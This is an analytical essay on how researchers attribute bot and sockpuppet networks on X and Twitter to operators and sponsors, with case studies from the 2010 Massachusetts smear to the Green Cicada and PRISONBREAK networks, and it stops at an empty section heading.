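Posting during Chinese office hours can be good evidence of where an operator is but no evidence of what kind of organisation it is. If 80% of state units and 80% of Chinese sellers would post in those hours, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and a researcher who started with odds of one to three in favour of a state unit still has those odds. If only 5% of operators in Ohio would post then, the likelihood ratio favouring a Chinese operator over one in Ohio is 16.

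The table adds some other observations, with invented figures:

| Observation | Chance if a state unit | Chance if a seller in China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts in Beijing office hours | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| Stops for the Chinese New Year | 70% | 70% | 1 |
| Also advertises casinos | 5% | 50% | 0.1 |
| Quotes an official statement before its release | 10% | 0.5% | 20 |

The holiday doesn't change the odds of a state unit, though it looks impressive alongside the office hours. The casino advertisements lower those odds from 1:3 to 1:30. The early quotation multiplies them by 20, to 2:3, which is a 40% chance if the observations are independent.

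Nobody knows these percentages, so researchers have to guess them. To make even a rough guess, they have to ask how often the rival explanation would produce the same evidence, which they can skip when they only list suspicious facts. The table compares two possible operators, a state unit and a seller, but the seller's customer may be the government. The government may therefore have sponsored the network even if a state unit probably didn't run it.

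### How each kind of evidence can mislead

Working hours can suggest an operator's time zone, but not which country in that zone the operator is in. Taiwan, the Philippines, Singapore and Western Australia all share Beijing's time. An operator can also schedule posts to suit the audience, as whoever ran the pro-Trump network that Alethea found may have done.

Mistakes in English can suggest where an operator grew up. A native Russian speaker, for example, might leave out every "the". But Russian speakers live in many countries, and an operator can copy someone else's text or use a language model to remove most such mistakes.

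A website's registration record can contain a name, address and date, but the registrant may have hidden those details, as the owner of fox8's websites did, or entered false ones. Even an accurate record identifies only the website's owner, who may not be the person running the accounts that promote the site.

CrazyKhazei, a joke Twitter account from Massachusetts, mocked Alan Khazei, a Democrat running for the US Senate. According to The Phoenix's *Crazy On Twitter* (2011), a local Twitter user suspected that an aide to Republican Senator Scott Brown was behind it because of something on the aide's own account. A reporter then found that a Republican consultant whose firm worked with Brown had registered CrazyKhazei.com. The two clues pointed to different people in Brown's circle. They may have worked together, or the consultant may have registered the name after seeing the joke. Neither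 clue shows whether Brown knew.

Reused material, such as a photograph or a website template, can connect an unknown network to a known one. The strength of this evidence depends on who else could have used the material. Anyone can copy a picture, and criminals copy successful scams. An advertising code that sends a website's income to one bank account is much better evidence, because anyone else who used the code would be sending their income to that account's owner.

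Leaked documents can reveal a client and a price, which researchers can almost never learn from the accounts themselves. But people who leak documents may forge them or leave some out. Researchers can check a leaked list of accounts by seeing whether it includes accounts they had already connected but not yet published, because a forger would have had no way to know about them.

The most common and weakest argument is that whoever benefits must be responsible. In Mexico, critics of public figures used hashtags such as #YaMeCansé to organise and draw attention to misconduct. After a hashtag began to trend, thousands of accounts posted nonsense or near-identical messages with it. This set off Twitter's spam defences, which removed the hashtag from the trending list. People called the accounts "Peñabots" after President Enrique Peña Nieto, who benefited from the attack. First Draft's *Sockpuppets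 and spambots* considers the intent and effect clear but calls it difficult to say with certainty who was behind the attack. The president's party, his allies and any official whom the hashtags criticised also benefited, and any of them, or the president, could have paid for it without telling the others.

Motive can help rule people out or suggest where to look. It is weaker evidence that a particular sponsor was responsible, because others may have wanted the same thing, and sometimes a rival wanted that sponsor to be blamed.

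### Nine accounts in Massachusetts

One of the first political cases on Twitter was a smear in the 2010 Massachusetts Senate election between Martha Coakley, the Democrat, and Scott Brown, the Republican. The case is small enough to trace from the accounts towards a sponsor.

Metaxas and Mustafaraj (2010), in *From Obscurity to Prominence in Minutes*, used the election to show how Twitter posts could reach the first page of search results within minutes. They were collecting every post with either candidate's name in the week before the vote, so they still had the evidence after Twitter had suspended the accounts. In a later account of the case, Mustafaraj and Metaxas (2017), in *The Fake News Spreading Plague*, describe what happened:

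- On 15 January, four days before the election, somebody created nine accounts within 15 minutes, with names such as CoakleyAgainstU and CoakleyCatholic.
- About four hours later, the accounts began to send replies to strangers. They sent 929 in 138 minutes, to 573 different users.
- Every reply linked to coakleysaidit.com. The website used a recording of Coakley out of context to support the false claim that she opposed the employment of Catholics in emergency rooms.
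- Somebody had registered the website that same day.

Of the 573 recipients, 96% had posted about the election during the four hours before the replies began. The operator had apparently used those hours to collect the names of people who were already interested. About a quarter of the recipients (143) passed the message on to their followers, about 61,700 in total.

The evidence for a single controller is strong, because nine strangers would not choose matching names within a quarter of an hour and then promote one website at the same pace. *Detecting and Tracking the Spread of Astroturf Memes in Microblog Streams* (Ratkiewicz, Conover and colleagues, 2010) uses the case as an example of political "astroturf", a campaign run by one person or organisation that looks like a spontaneous movement. The paper also stresses that many of those who spread such a message may be legitimate users whom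 the original accounts have deceived. The reposts by 143 people show how far the message spread, but they don't help identify who started it.

The accounts promoted the website on its first day, when it had hardly any readers, so whoever ran them probably owned the site, worked with the owner or had heard about it from the owner. If the site had existed for a year, any of its readers could have decided to promote it. A registration record was therefore stronger evidence here than in the case of CrazyKhazei.

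Gayo-Avello (2012), in *A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data*, attributes the smear to a Republican group, while Science News calls the source of the messages anonymous. Both descriptions can be right, because the accounts gave no name but somebody could still have traced the website. A group that opposed Coakley would be a plausible operator and sponsor, since a political organisation can use its own staff and money. But such a group can act without the knowledge of the candidate it favours, so attributing the smear to a Republican group does not attribute it to Brown's campaign, although both wanted Coakley to lose.

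### The alleged operator of the Bursty botnet

For spam, the linked websites are usually the best lead, because a spammer has to bring people to a page that collects their money or data. The Bursty botnet's links led to a phishing page at facebook-goodies.com, among other places. Echeverria and colleagues found that the most common domains, after Google and two link shorteners, were four .ru addresses, including dietagolder670.ru and goroskopsiris2346.ru. Each of the four appeared in 51,000 to 55,000 links.

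The similar totals suggest that the program worked through a list of addresses and gave each about the same share. The names also seem to be generated by a program, from a Russian word for "diet" or "horoscope", some letters and a number.

The Russian words and the .ru endings suggest that the operator knew some Russian or bought the addresses from somebody who did. They don't show that the operator was in Russia, because people in other countries speak Russian and can register .ru addresses. They also don't show that the victims were Russian.

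Echeverria and colleagues write that this information "and further research" allowed them to find the alleged botmaster. Their 2017 paper neither names the botmaster nor describes the method, and it leaves the detailed analysis of the attack to a later publication. Readers can check the evidence for a single controller, such as the registration dates and the two-minute lifespan, but have to take the identification of that controller on trust. "Alleged" is appropriate because the accusation could be wrong even if the rest of the paper is right.

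Many dubious websites run affiliate programmes, which pay a commission to anyone who sends them customers, so a researcher who assumes that a website's owner operates the botnet promoting it may accuse the wrong person. According to ZeroFox, the pornographic websites promoted by SIREN belonged to a network that an email botnet was also promoting. The two botnets could have had the same operator, or two operators could have signed up to earn commission from the same business. If both botnets' links contained the same affiliate code, that would be much better evidence of a common operator, because the commission from both would have gone to one account.

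### The flood of Russian election hashtags

In December 2011, people in Moscow protested against the results of Russia's parliamentary election, and many Twitter accounts flooded the protesters' hashtags with incomprehensible posts and political insults. Thomas, Grier and Paxson studied the attack in *Adapting Social Spam Infrastructure for Political Censorship*. Besides the posts, they had data that outsiders almost never have, including the email and IP addresses used to register each account and the IP addresses used to log in to it from November 2011 to January 2012.

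The researchers began with everyone who had used #триумфальная, the name of the square where the protests started, on 5 or 6 December. They then looked at the other hashtags these users had posted and built a list of 20 that at least 1,500 accounts had used. In total, 46,846 accounts had posted with one of the 20. Twitter's spam software had already suspended 24,203 of them, and the researchers identified another 1,657 from patterns in their names and email addresses. This gave 25,860 bots, which had sent 440,793 posts in two days and as many as 1,846 in one minute.

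Of the suspended accounts, 99.5% had a unique address from the Russian email provider mail.ru. Their usernames, real names and email addresses followed four patterns. The researchers kept the patterns secret so that spammers couldn't avoid them. When they applied the patterns to every account registered with a mail.ru address in the past year, they found 975,283 matches. They checked 150 of these by hand and judged 4% to be mistakes.

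Less than 3% of the accounts in this pool took part in the attack, and about 80% had never posted and had no followers. Thomas and colleagues conclude that a business had registered the accounts in bulk and that the attackers had probably bought some of them. They name buyaccs.com as an example of such a business.

The four patterns came from the software that registered the accounts, so they identify the manufacturer, whose other customers may have wanted the accounts for non-political purposes such as selling pills. An outsider who found the patterns without the rest of the evidence could easily have announced a botnet of almost a million accounts run by one political operator.

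To show that one party controlled the accounts in the attack, the researchers used traces that appeared after the accounts were sold. A typical bot followed 121 accounts, 76% of them other bots, and had 122 followers, 85% of them bots from the same attack. Most of the manufacturer's unsold accounts had no connections, so someone else must have created the connections between the bots. Some of these connections dated from May 2011, seven months before the attack. That same month, 4,215 of the accounts posted for the first time, with messages mocking a prominent Russian anti-corruption blogger.

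Thomas and colleagues argue that the attackers owned the accounts rather than renting them by the day, because the messages were uniform. If different spammers had taken turns, the accounts' histories should have contained a mixture of unrelated advertisements. This is convincing evidence against ordinary rental, but it doesn't rule out a contractor who bought the accounts, linked them together and then worked for one political client for seven months, or for several clients with the same enemies.

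The login records did little to show where the attackers were. Russia accounted for 56% of logins by legitimate users in the same conversations, but only 1% of logins by the bots. The largest share of bot logins, 14%, came from Japan. This is not good evidence that the attack came from there, because the attackers evidently sent their traffic through other people's computers, using at least 11,356 different internet addresses on 6 December alone. Most of the addresses seem to have belonged to home connections, and the computers behind them were probably part of a conventional botnet, either infected with malware or sold as relays.

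The researchers also compared the internet addresses with a blacklist of 47 million that had sent junk email or spread malware. The blacklist contained 39% of the bots' addresses and 21% of the legitimate users' addresses, so being on the list multiplies the odds that an address is a bot's by only about 1.9.

The researchers knew how the attackers had registered the accounts, when they had logged in and from which IP addresses, but still described the attackers as unknown. The targets of the messages suggest a sponsor who disliked the opposition, which could have been the government, the ruling party, a youth group that supported it or a businessman hoping for favours. Twitter's records could not show which, because the sponsor did not need to use Twitter. Evidence of the sponsor's identity would have been in messages between the sponsor and the attackers, or in a record of payment.

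### Accounts for sale

Anyone can still buy activity of this kind, and the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga regularly does so to test the platforms. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), the centre set up 28 fake accounts on seven platforms, including X, between September and November 2025. It published 126 harmless posts from them and ordered likes, comments, shares, views and followers from ten sellers.

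The orders cost about €250, almost the same total the study gives for a separate test with advertisements. They brought 37,814 likes, 17,553 comments, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views from 30,011 identifiable accounts. On X, €10 bought 156,000 views. Ready-made accounts on X and Instagram were the cheapest, at about one euro cent each.

The NATO centre in Riga was only a small customer of the network. An outsider would have seen all 30,011 accounts promoting posts by a few obscure users. If the outsider had traced those users to Riga and assumed that whoever benefits from a network runs it, they would naturally have concluded that the centre operated the bots.

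The accounts had plenty of other work. Most of what they promoted was cryptocurrency scams and other commercial material, but some of it was political:

- On X, they reposted criticism of the European Union's Digital Services Act, of the Biden administration and of the Democratic Party.
- On Bluesky, they followed accounts that criticised Donald Trump.
- On Facebook, they followed Indian politicians and pages that attacked Argentina's president, Javier Milei.
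- On VKontakte, a Russian social network, they spread pro-Kremlin posts.
- On four platforms, including X, they promoted material about China's military strength.

No single government or party would want everything on this list, so it fits a market in which many sponsors use the same suppliers. The list doesn't prove that any one seller worked for opposing sides, because the study combines the accounts from all ten sellers and the clearest opposites appeared on different platforms.

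The list is also poor evidence against the people on it. If bots follow a politician, the politician may have paid for them, but so could a supporter or an opponent who hoped to cause embarrassment. It is also possible that nobody paid, since bots often follow well-known accounts to look normal. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues suggest that the Chinese military material may reflect a rise in demand, but say their experiment can't establish the cause.

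The centre paid the ten sellers a total of about $230 in cryptocurrency on one day, and Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit tried to trace the payments. Cryptocurrency payments are public, but they show addresses, which are long strings of characters, rather than names. The unit could reliably trace only four of the ten payments to an address that belonged to the seller. The other six went through payment companies that pool many customers' money before paying it out, so the public record no longer shows whose money went where.

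The investigators could add up what had arrived at the four addresses since their first use:

| Seller | Payments | Total | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RU1 | 681 | $265,261 | $390 |
| UK2 | 1,307 | $123,714 | $95 |
| US1 | 42 | $36,152 | $861 |
| UK1 | 77 | $7,808 | $101 |

The number of payments suggests that at least two of the sellers had many customers, although one customer can pay many times and a payment company may combine several customers' money. The study labels each seller with a code such as RU1 or UK2, but warns that the code may not match the seller's real location or legal identity. The centre could not be sure where its suppliers were, even after buying from them.

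RU1's income was very high in 2024, a year with many elections, and fell sharply afterwards. Political orders might explain this, or the seller might have switched to a new payment address, which takes seconds to create. An investigator could distinguish the two using records from the seller or the exchange that held its money, but would need their cooperation or a legal order to see those records.

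In this market, researchers who study accounts from the outside can't identify a sponsor just by identifying a network, because shared registration dates, names and internet addresses may all come from the seller. Evidence about a sponsor has to come from what the accounts were hired to do, for instance if a group of them suddenly stops advertising casinos and spends three weeks attacking one mayor. Even that would show only what someone had ordered and when, not who had paid for it.

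### Court records and the platform's own list

Investigators with legal powers can go further, because they can demand emails, bank records and testimony. In early 2018 a federal grand jury in Washington indicted the Internet Research Agency, two other organisations and 13 Russians for conspiring to interfere in American politics, including the 2016 election, according to Charlotte Magazine's *Clemson Profs Unveil Russian Trolls’ Information War, Tweet By Tweet*. An indictment is weaker than a conviction because it is an accusation not yet tested at trial, but it names people and specific acts, which the accused can dispute and prosecutors may have to prove.

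Twitter separately published an archive of all the accounts that it linked to the company with high confidence. DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* describes some nine million posts by thousands of accounts between 2012 and September 2017. The indictment concerns an organisation and its staff, and a researcher could not use it alone to decide whether a given account was theirs. The archive identifies the accounts, but outsiders can't repeat Twitter's work in linking them to the company because they don't have its records.

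Identifying a network or its operator does not automatically identify a sponsor. The claim of Russian government sponsorship came from the Senate committee, which concluded, in words Ferrara quotes, that "the Russian government interfered" in the election. A reader can therefore accept that the Internet Research Agency ran the accounts while doubting the government's role. Accepting that role is also no reason to blame the government for every pro-Russian account on Twitter.

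Official lists also go out of date. DFRLab reports that after the operation was exposed in the autumn of 2017, it created new accounts that posed as Americans on both sides of politics. To link the new accounts to the old ones, researchers have to show that they share something other people would have been unlikely to copy. Publishing the old accounts makes this harder, because anyone can then imitate them.

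## Networks that researchers have linked to governments

Researchers rarely have the kind of evidence they had on the Internet Research Agency, such as a court record or a platform's list of accounts. Between 2024 and 2026, they linked several networks on X to China, Iran and Israel, relying mainly on posts, profile details and, after November 2025, X's country labels. The evidence that the accounts were coordinated is mostly good, but the evidence linking them to governments is mostly about where the operators were and whose interests the posts served.

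### Green Cicada

In May 2024 a group of X accounts malfunctioned and all posted the same AI-generated response. This led analysts at CyberCX, an Australian security company, to a network of at least 5,000 accounts, which they named Green Cicada. Most of the accounts were dormant. The active ones reworded and amplified other people's political posts, mainly about the United States, and both criticised and supported Kamala Harris.

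CyberCX's *Green Cicada Network* (2024) concluded that a system built on a language model "almost certainly" controlled the network's accounts and was "likely" an unfinished tool for influence operations. CyberCX strongly associated the system with China because it probably used a Chinese-language model and had links to an AI researcher affiliated with Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. But the analysts also thought that one person might have developed it and that it might run on high-end consumer hardware, so it could have been a state project, a company's prototype or a private experiment.

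Public statements soon dropped the qualifications. CyberCX (2024) stated as fact in a press release that a Chinese-language model controlled the network. Two days later, the University of Technology Sydney (2024) called the model "a China based LLM", or large language model, in an article for journalists. But an operator in any country can use a Chinese model. According to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), US officials and security researchers said that Iran and groups in Israel had also used freely downloadable Chinese models to create and run fake accounts.

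In February 2026, researchers at Clemson University reported what they considered the network's return. In *A New Brood*, Murray, Linvill and Warren (2026) wrote that it was "very likely that this network originates in China". The Australian news site Crikey described the evidence. Of the 130 accounts, 62 posed as Americans, 41 as Filipinos and 27 as Australians. The 27 "Australian" accounts had been stolen from real people, and several had posted quite different material until June 2025.

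A language model wrote at least some of the posts. One account posted a request for "the news event so I can write a relevant Twitter post", which suggests that nobody read the text first.

The case for a Chinese origin has three parts:

- Eight accounts had data that pointed directly to China. X labelled some accounts in the network as connected through its "China Android App".
- Some posts compared Australian food and habits unfavourably with Chinese ones. In November, accounts of all three supposed nationalities spread corruption allegations against Ferdinand Marcos Jr, the president of the Philippines and a frequent target of Chinese propaganda.
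- The phrasing, post lengths, hashtags and network structure resembled those of the 2024 accounts.

The eight accounts are evidence of where the network was run. They make up only 6% of it, but an operator who hid the accounts' locations and occasionally slipped would expose about that share. The posts suited the Chinese government, but also Chinese nationalists and, in the Philippine case, Marcos's domestic opponents. The network could resemble the earlier one because separate operators used the same model with similar prompts. Even if one operator ran both, that would be little evidence of state involvement, because CyberCX had not established who ran the earlier network.

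According to one leaked post from the 2024 network, the model "must follow the guidelines and principles set by the Chinese government". Crikey describes this as part of the accounts' instructions, but it reads more like a refusal, similar to those that exposed fox8. Chinese companies have to make their public chatbots comply with official rules, whoever uses them, so the post is good evidence that the model was Chinese but poor evidence that a government was using it.

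The published evidence supports the view that the network was run from China, but it does not show that the state directed it. Crikey reports that neither CyberCX nor Clemson could prove that the government ran the accounts, though the Clemson report's subtitle, "The Return of China's Green Cicada", could easily give readers a different impression. A private contractor could realistically have run them instead. DiResta describes another case in which OpenAI linked a network's operators to a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial-level government clients.

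X suspended 130 accounts after Crikey asked about them, but it did not answer Crikey's questions, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's digest *X’s pro-China takedown highlights a bigger transparency gap* (2026).

### A foreign state without evidence

On 19 August 2024, less than a week after CyberCX announced its discovery, at least 37 accounts on X posted similar messages supporting the Australian senator Linda Reynolds, who was suing a former staffer for defamation. Users speculated that Reynolds had paid for the posts, but her spokesperson denied it. News reports then suggested that a foreign actor was responsible, and some said it was likely a foreign state. Reynolds's lawyer told the court that foreign state actors might be targeting her.

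Elise Thomas (2024), in *Generative AI Will Increase Misinformation About Disinformation*, examined the accounts and found no evidence for either theory. The accounts posted on both sides of politics in Australia, Canada and the United States, apparently in response to the news. One account might claim to be a woman in Los Angeles in one post and a Canadian in the next. The messages looked like a campaign for Reynolds only to people who had not read the accounts' other posts. Many of the accounts followed cryptocurrency and marketing accounts, so the operator may have wanted to sell them as followers and used the generated posts to make them look real.

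Thomas argues that claims of state involvement need strong evidence because state operations are a tiny share of activity on any platform. As with rare bots, the conclusion depends on the starting odds. If one network in 100 is state-run, evidence that is ten times as likely to appear in a state-run network as in a commercial one still leaves only a 9% chance that a state is responsible. The odds of state involvement are much higher for a network that spends months promoting one government's position, but the researcher still has to consider whether contractors or supporters are running it.

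### The 330-account network

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, described one such network in *Chinese Online Influence Operation Spreads Anti-American Conspiracy Claims* (February 2026). The network had more than 330 accounts on X, Tumblr, Blogspot, Quora and YouTube. The largest of its six clusters, with 151 accounts, addressed Americans and blamed Donald Trump for worsening the fentanyl crisis. Other clusters attacked Uyghur activists, the Japanese prime minister and Marcos, or accused the United States of manipulating an election in Honduras and plotting with Taiwan.

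Accounts in the largest cluster had almost no followers, but their posts received thousands of coordinated replies and reposts from other fake accounts. The NATO centre's experiment showed that anyone can buy such activity, so the accounts that wrote the posts and those that amplified them may have had different operators. FDD does not explain how it found the network or how much of it was automated.

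The Foundation for Defense of Democracies attributes the network to China for four reasons. The posts matched Beijing's messages. The tactics resembled those of Spamouflage, a long-running pro-Beijing campaign that US prosecutors have traced to government-linked entities. X labeled several accounts as based in Hong Kong or connected to the China Android app. The accounts were also busiest during Chinese business hours.

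The range of subjects is the best evidence of a political purpose. A spam seller has little reason to post about Uyghur activists, Honduran vote counts and Japanese politics, but all six themes suited Beijing. The labels and working hours support the view that the operators were in China. This evidence does not show whether they were a government office or a contractor, and other operators could copy Spamouflage's tactics. FDD considers no alternative explanations and includes no response from Beijing. It first calls the operation "likely connected to China" and later "very likely Chinese", without explaining why it became more confident.

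FDD also uses the case to argue that the US government should create a permanent, central body to identify, attribute and disrupt foreign influence operations. The body would be modelled on the dismantled Foreign Malign Influence Center, and a National Security Council official would coordinate "offensive and defensive responses". A network run by a foreign state supports that proposal better than one run by a marketing firm would. This doesn't make the attribution wrong, but it makes FDD's omission of alternative explanations more important.

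### The Revolutionary Guards network

In *From Texas to Tehran*, Murray and Linvill (2026) describe at least 62 accounts on X, Instagram and Bluesky as "affiliated with" the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that protects Iran's regime. One group posted in Spanish and claimed to be in Texas, California, Venezuela or Chile. The other posted in English and claimed to be in Scotland, England or Ireland. The Jerusalem Post counts 61 accounts and 59,403 original posts.

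These accounts were probably sockpuppets rather than a botnet. Linvill told PolitiFact that Iranian campaigns create accounts "by hand", place them in particular online communities and use the influence they gain over time.

The clearest public evidence was a change in what the accounts posted about. They had spent months building a following, partly with posts about local causes such as Scottish independence. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February 2026, they "completely pivoted" to footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and other enemies, Ella Murray told Euronews (2026). Although many real people also turned to the war, and some sided with Iran, the accounts were posing as Texans, Chileans and Scots, who would be unlikely to abandon their own politics together and start celebrating Iranian missiles. The switch is strong evidence of coordination in Iran's interest,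 but it doesn't show whether the accounts were run by the Guards, another Iranian agency, a contractor or an organised group of supporters.

The link to the Guards depends more on the accounts' history. In 2024, Clemson Media Forensics Hub's *Hiding Under the Kilt* attributed an earlier network on X to people working "by or on behalf of" the Guards. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue also studied four accounts whose owners claimed to live in Belfast. Its *Irish unity, Palestine and Soleimani* cites other research that connected those accounts to Iranian state infrastructure and to an Iranian influence operation that Microsoft calls Storm-2035.

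When an attribution relies on an earlier one, any doubt about the earlier one also applies to it. If there were a 90% chance that the new accounts belonged to the old network, and an 80% chance that the Guards had run the old network, this evidence alone would give a 72% chance that the Guards ran the new accounts.

### PRISONBREAK

*We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025), a report from the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, describes a network of more than 50 X accounts that posed as Iranians and called for the overthrow of the Iranian government. The researchers named the network PRISONBREAK and set out in detail the alternative explanations for who ran it.

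Linvill found the first 37 accounts. They posted at the same hours, used the same application, shared identical strings of hashtags and had stolen or anonymous pictures. Almost all were created in 2023 but did not post until January 2025. The final list contains 53 accounts. Fittarelli and colleagues write that all of them were created in 2023, but their list dates one to February 2025.

The researchers could also see partly masked versions of the accounts' email addresses. About half used the same domain, which began with "b" and did not match any of the common providers they checked. Fifty unconnected Iranians would be unlikely to have chosen it so often, so this is good evidence that the same person or group controlled the accounts.

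People seem to have run the accounts by hand. At least 75% of the posts came from X's website, although most users prefer the mobile app, and activity rose at about 7:00 UTC and declined after 15:00. The researchers infer that a professional team worked at desktop computers and used AI mainly to make videos and images. The hours fit a working day in Israel, but also in much of the Middle East, eastern Europe and East Africa. A count of posts by weekday would be more informative, because Israeli offices usually close on Friday and Saturday and American ones on Saturday and Sunday.

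The main evidence for Israel is the timing of posts on 23 June 2025, when the Israeli air force bombed Evin Prison in Tehran:

| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:17 | Earliest time in Human Rights Watch's estimate of when the strikes took place |
| 11:52 | A PRISONBREAK account mentions an explosion at the prison |
| 12:05 | Another posts an AI-generated video of a strike on the entrance |
| 12:06 | The first apparently genuine video of the aftermath appears on X |
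| 12:09 | A separate account, @TelAviv_Tehran, posts a different AI-generated video of the prison burning |
| 12:18 | Latest time in the estimate |
| 12:36 | The network begins to urge people to go to the prison and free the inmates |

Several international news outlets republished the 12:05 video as real. Fittarelli and colleagues conclude that the operators probably knew about the attack in advance. But up to 48 minutes had passed since the first strike, and video generators could already make a short clip in a few minutes. Two different fake videos appeared within four minutes, and a professionally edited one followed within an hour of the bombing, which makes preparation more likely. The researchers accept that a professional group might have done this without warning. A fake showing specific damage that nobody outside the prison could yet have known about would be much stronger evidence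 of advance knowledge.

The researchers have medium confidence that PRISONBREAK coordinated with @TelAviv_Tehran, which openly promoted friendship between Israelis and Iranians. Of 83 accounts that had reposted one of its messages, 70 looked like purchased engagement, and all 70 had also promoted PRISONBREAK. That overlap could arise if both had bought engagement from the same seller. The timing of shared videos is better evidence. Timestamps in the post numbers listed in the study's appendix show that a PRISONBREAK account posted one video about 13 minutes before @TelAviv_Tehran did, and that @TelAviv_Tehran posted another about six minutes before PRISONBREAK. Such short gaps in both directions suggest cooperation more than one side copying the other, although both could have copied a third source.

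To weigh the possible sponsors, the researchers used a method called analysis of competing hypotheses. They listed the evidence and marked whether each item was consistent with each explanation, inconsistent with it or compatible with either answer:

- An Israeli agency, or a contractor working for it: high likelihood.
- The US government: medium-high likelihood. It had the technical means and might have known about the bombing, but the working hours and the promotion of a pro-Israeli account fitted badly.
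- Another government: low likelihood, mainly because it would probably not have known Israel's plans.

These labels make more sense as a ranking of how well each explanation fits, because they can't be probabilities in the ordinary sense. If only one of the three explanations can be true and Israel has a better than even chance, the United States must have a less than even chance, which few people would call "medium-high".

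Some of the evidence is also weaker than the ranking implies. The researchers treat the Israeli foreign minister's sharing of the fake video as evidence against American responsibility, but the minister may have believed it was real, as the news outlets did. All three explanations involve governments, but Dawn (2025) reports that some of the accounts also promoted Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of Iran's last shah. An exile organisation with paid staff in the region would also explain the working hours, the message and the friendliness towards Israel, though it would have needed a tip or very fast work on 23 June.

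The researchers write that they "cannot conclusively attribute" the network, and their study includes no response from the Israeli government. A denial would have added little evidence, since a government would probably issue one whether or not it was responsible. The researchers are more confident about the sponsor than about the operator, because their leading explanation is that either an agency or its contractor ran the network.

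### How strong the wording is

The same words can express confidence in quite different claims:

| Network | Accounts | Automation | Wording about the source | What the public evidence best supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green Cicada, 2024 | At least 5,000 | A language-model system | "strongly associated with China" | One controller with links to China |
| Green Cicada, 2026 | 130 | AI-written posts, some on stolen accounts | "very likely" from China | One controller, probably in China |
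| FDD's network | More than 330 | Not established | "likely", then "very likely" Chinese | Coordination, probably from China |
| Guards network | At least 62 | Apparently run by hand | "affiliated with" the Guards | Coordination in Iran's interest; the link to the Guards depends on earlier research |
| PRISONBREAK | More than 50 | People using AI-made media | Israel "most likely"; not conclusive | One controller, with Israel the leading candidate for sponsor |

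On the scale US intelligence agencies use, "likely" means a 55% to 80% chance and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Neither Clemson nor FDD says it follows this scale, so readers have to guess how far apart the terms are. Clemson's "very likely" refers only to where Green Cicada originated. The phrase "affiliated with" links a network to a named organisation, but it gives no degree of confidence and could cover employees, contractors or loyal supporters.

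News coverage often stated these claims more strongly than the researchers had. The Jerusalem Post called the 62 accounts "the Islamic Republic's", and the blog Legal Insurrection wrote that they "link directly to" the Guards. *Tapping into America’s Distaste for Forever Wars*, a study of Bluesky by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, avoids this problem. It examines accounts chosen because they behaved like known Iranian ones, but states that these similarities "do not establish definitive Iranian attribution".

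### What outsiders could recheck

PRISONBREAK is the easiest case to check. Fittarelli and colleagues list all 53 usernames and link to some posts with their exact times, so anyone can check the sequence on 23 June while the posts or archived copies remain. Checking the posting hours requires more data, which the researchers got through Clemson's access to X.

FDD's brief contains no list of accounts, so readers can't repeat its count or see how many of the 330 had Chinese labels. X suspended the Green Cicada network, which stopped the abuse but also prevented outsiders from checking the eight profiles that pointed to China.

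Agreement between studies also counts for less if the same people worked on them. Linvill co-wrote the reports on Green Cicada, the Guards and PRISONBREAK. That experience helps in recognising related networks, but a mistaken assumption could affect all three reports. ISD's work on the Belfast accounts is useful because ISD is a separate organisation.

### False flags and volunteers

Operators often claim a false nationality. In March, FDD (2026) described eight pro-Iran accounts that presented themselves as Chinese, Russian or North Korean. They had reposted one another 286 times and published identical content 132 times. X's location labels connected six to West Asia, but FDD wrote that the operators' exact location "remains unclear". FDD was right to be more cautious than in its February brief. ISD's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* notes that anyone can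 distort these labels by using a VPN, a service that hides where a connection comes from.

A false flag goes further, because the operator plants clues for investigators to find. Eight Green Cicada accounts had a Chinese connection, and one supposedly American account posted an image with the watermark of China's state broadcaster. Someone could have planted these clues, but carelessness is a simpler explanation. A false flag would have required the operator to maintain 130 little-read accounts on the chance that researchers would notice them and draw the intended conclusion.

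Fittarelli and colleagues rule out Iran as the operator of the PRISONBREAK network because Iran was its target. That alone is not a good reason, since a government can stage a false flag against itself, and Iran's could benefit from making its opponents look like Israeli agents. A better reason is the risk Iran would have taken by spreading calls for revolt during a war, some of them viewed tens of thousands of times, and by inviting crowds to a prison full of dissidents.

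Sympathetic volunteers are harder to rule out, because they would share a government's opinions, react to the same events and might copy its material without taking orders. Posting during office hours is evidence against volunteers, who mostly post in their free time. So are stolen accounts and an obscure email domain, which volunteers have less need for. The months spent on false Scottish and Latin American identities in the Guards network suggest an organised effort, but a committed group of supporters could also have made its 62 accounts by hand.

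## What the platform can see and outsiders cannot

The researchers who studied PRISONBREAK could see the accounts' email addresses only in partly masked form. X had the full addresses, any phone numbers the owners had given, the IP address used for each login and details of the devices. Outsiders almost never get such records, so they have to trust the platform for part of the evidence when it announces that a network came from a particular country.

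### What private signals establish

Private signals are most useful for showing that the same operator runs a set of accounts. If one phone logs in to 50 accounts that claim to belong to 50 different people, most of those claims are probably false. A marketing agency may also log in to 50 accounts from one device, but its clients don't usually pretend to be unrelated people who share an opinion.

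An internet address is weaker evidence. People in the same household or office usually share one, and a mobile network may put thousands of customers behind the same address. Fifty accounts that use one address on a single afternoon could all belong to students at one university. If all 50 then move to a second address and later to a third, the overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Phone numbers and email addresses can also connect accounts, but they may only show who registered them. In the 2011 attack on Russian election hashtags, the email addresses pointed to a seller's stock of almost a million accounts, most of which took no part. Later logins can help distinguish the buyer from the seller, because an account that is sold usually starts connecting from different IP addresses and devices.

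The platform's main advantage in locating an operator is that it can record every login. If an operator runs 100 accounts through a VPN, logs in to each one twice a day and forgets to switch on the VPN once in 500 logins, the platform will record the operator's real IP address about every two and a half days.

Even a real IP address identifies only a connection, and the internet provider, not the platform, knows which customer was using it. DiResta, who worked on such cases at the Stanford Internet Observatory, writes that Twitter might be confident from private signals that a network was operating from China, but those signals did not always show who ran it, whether the government directed it or what it was for.

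### Twitter's objection to outside counts

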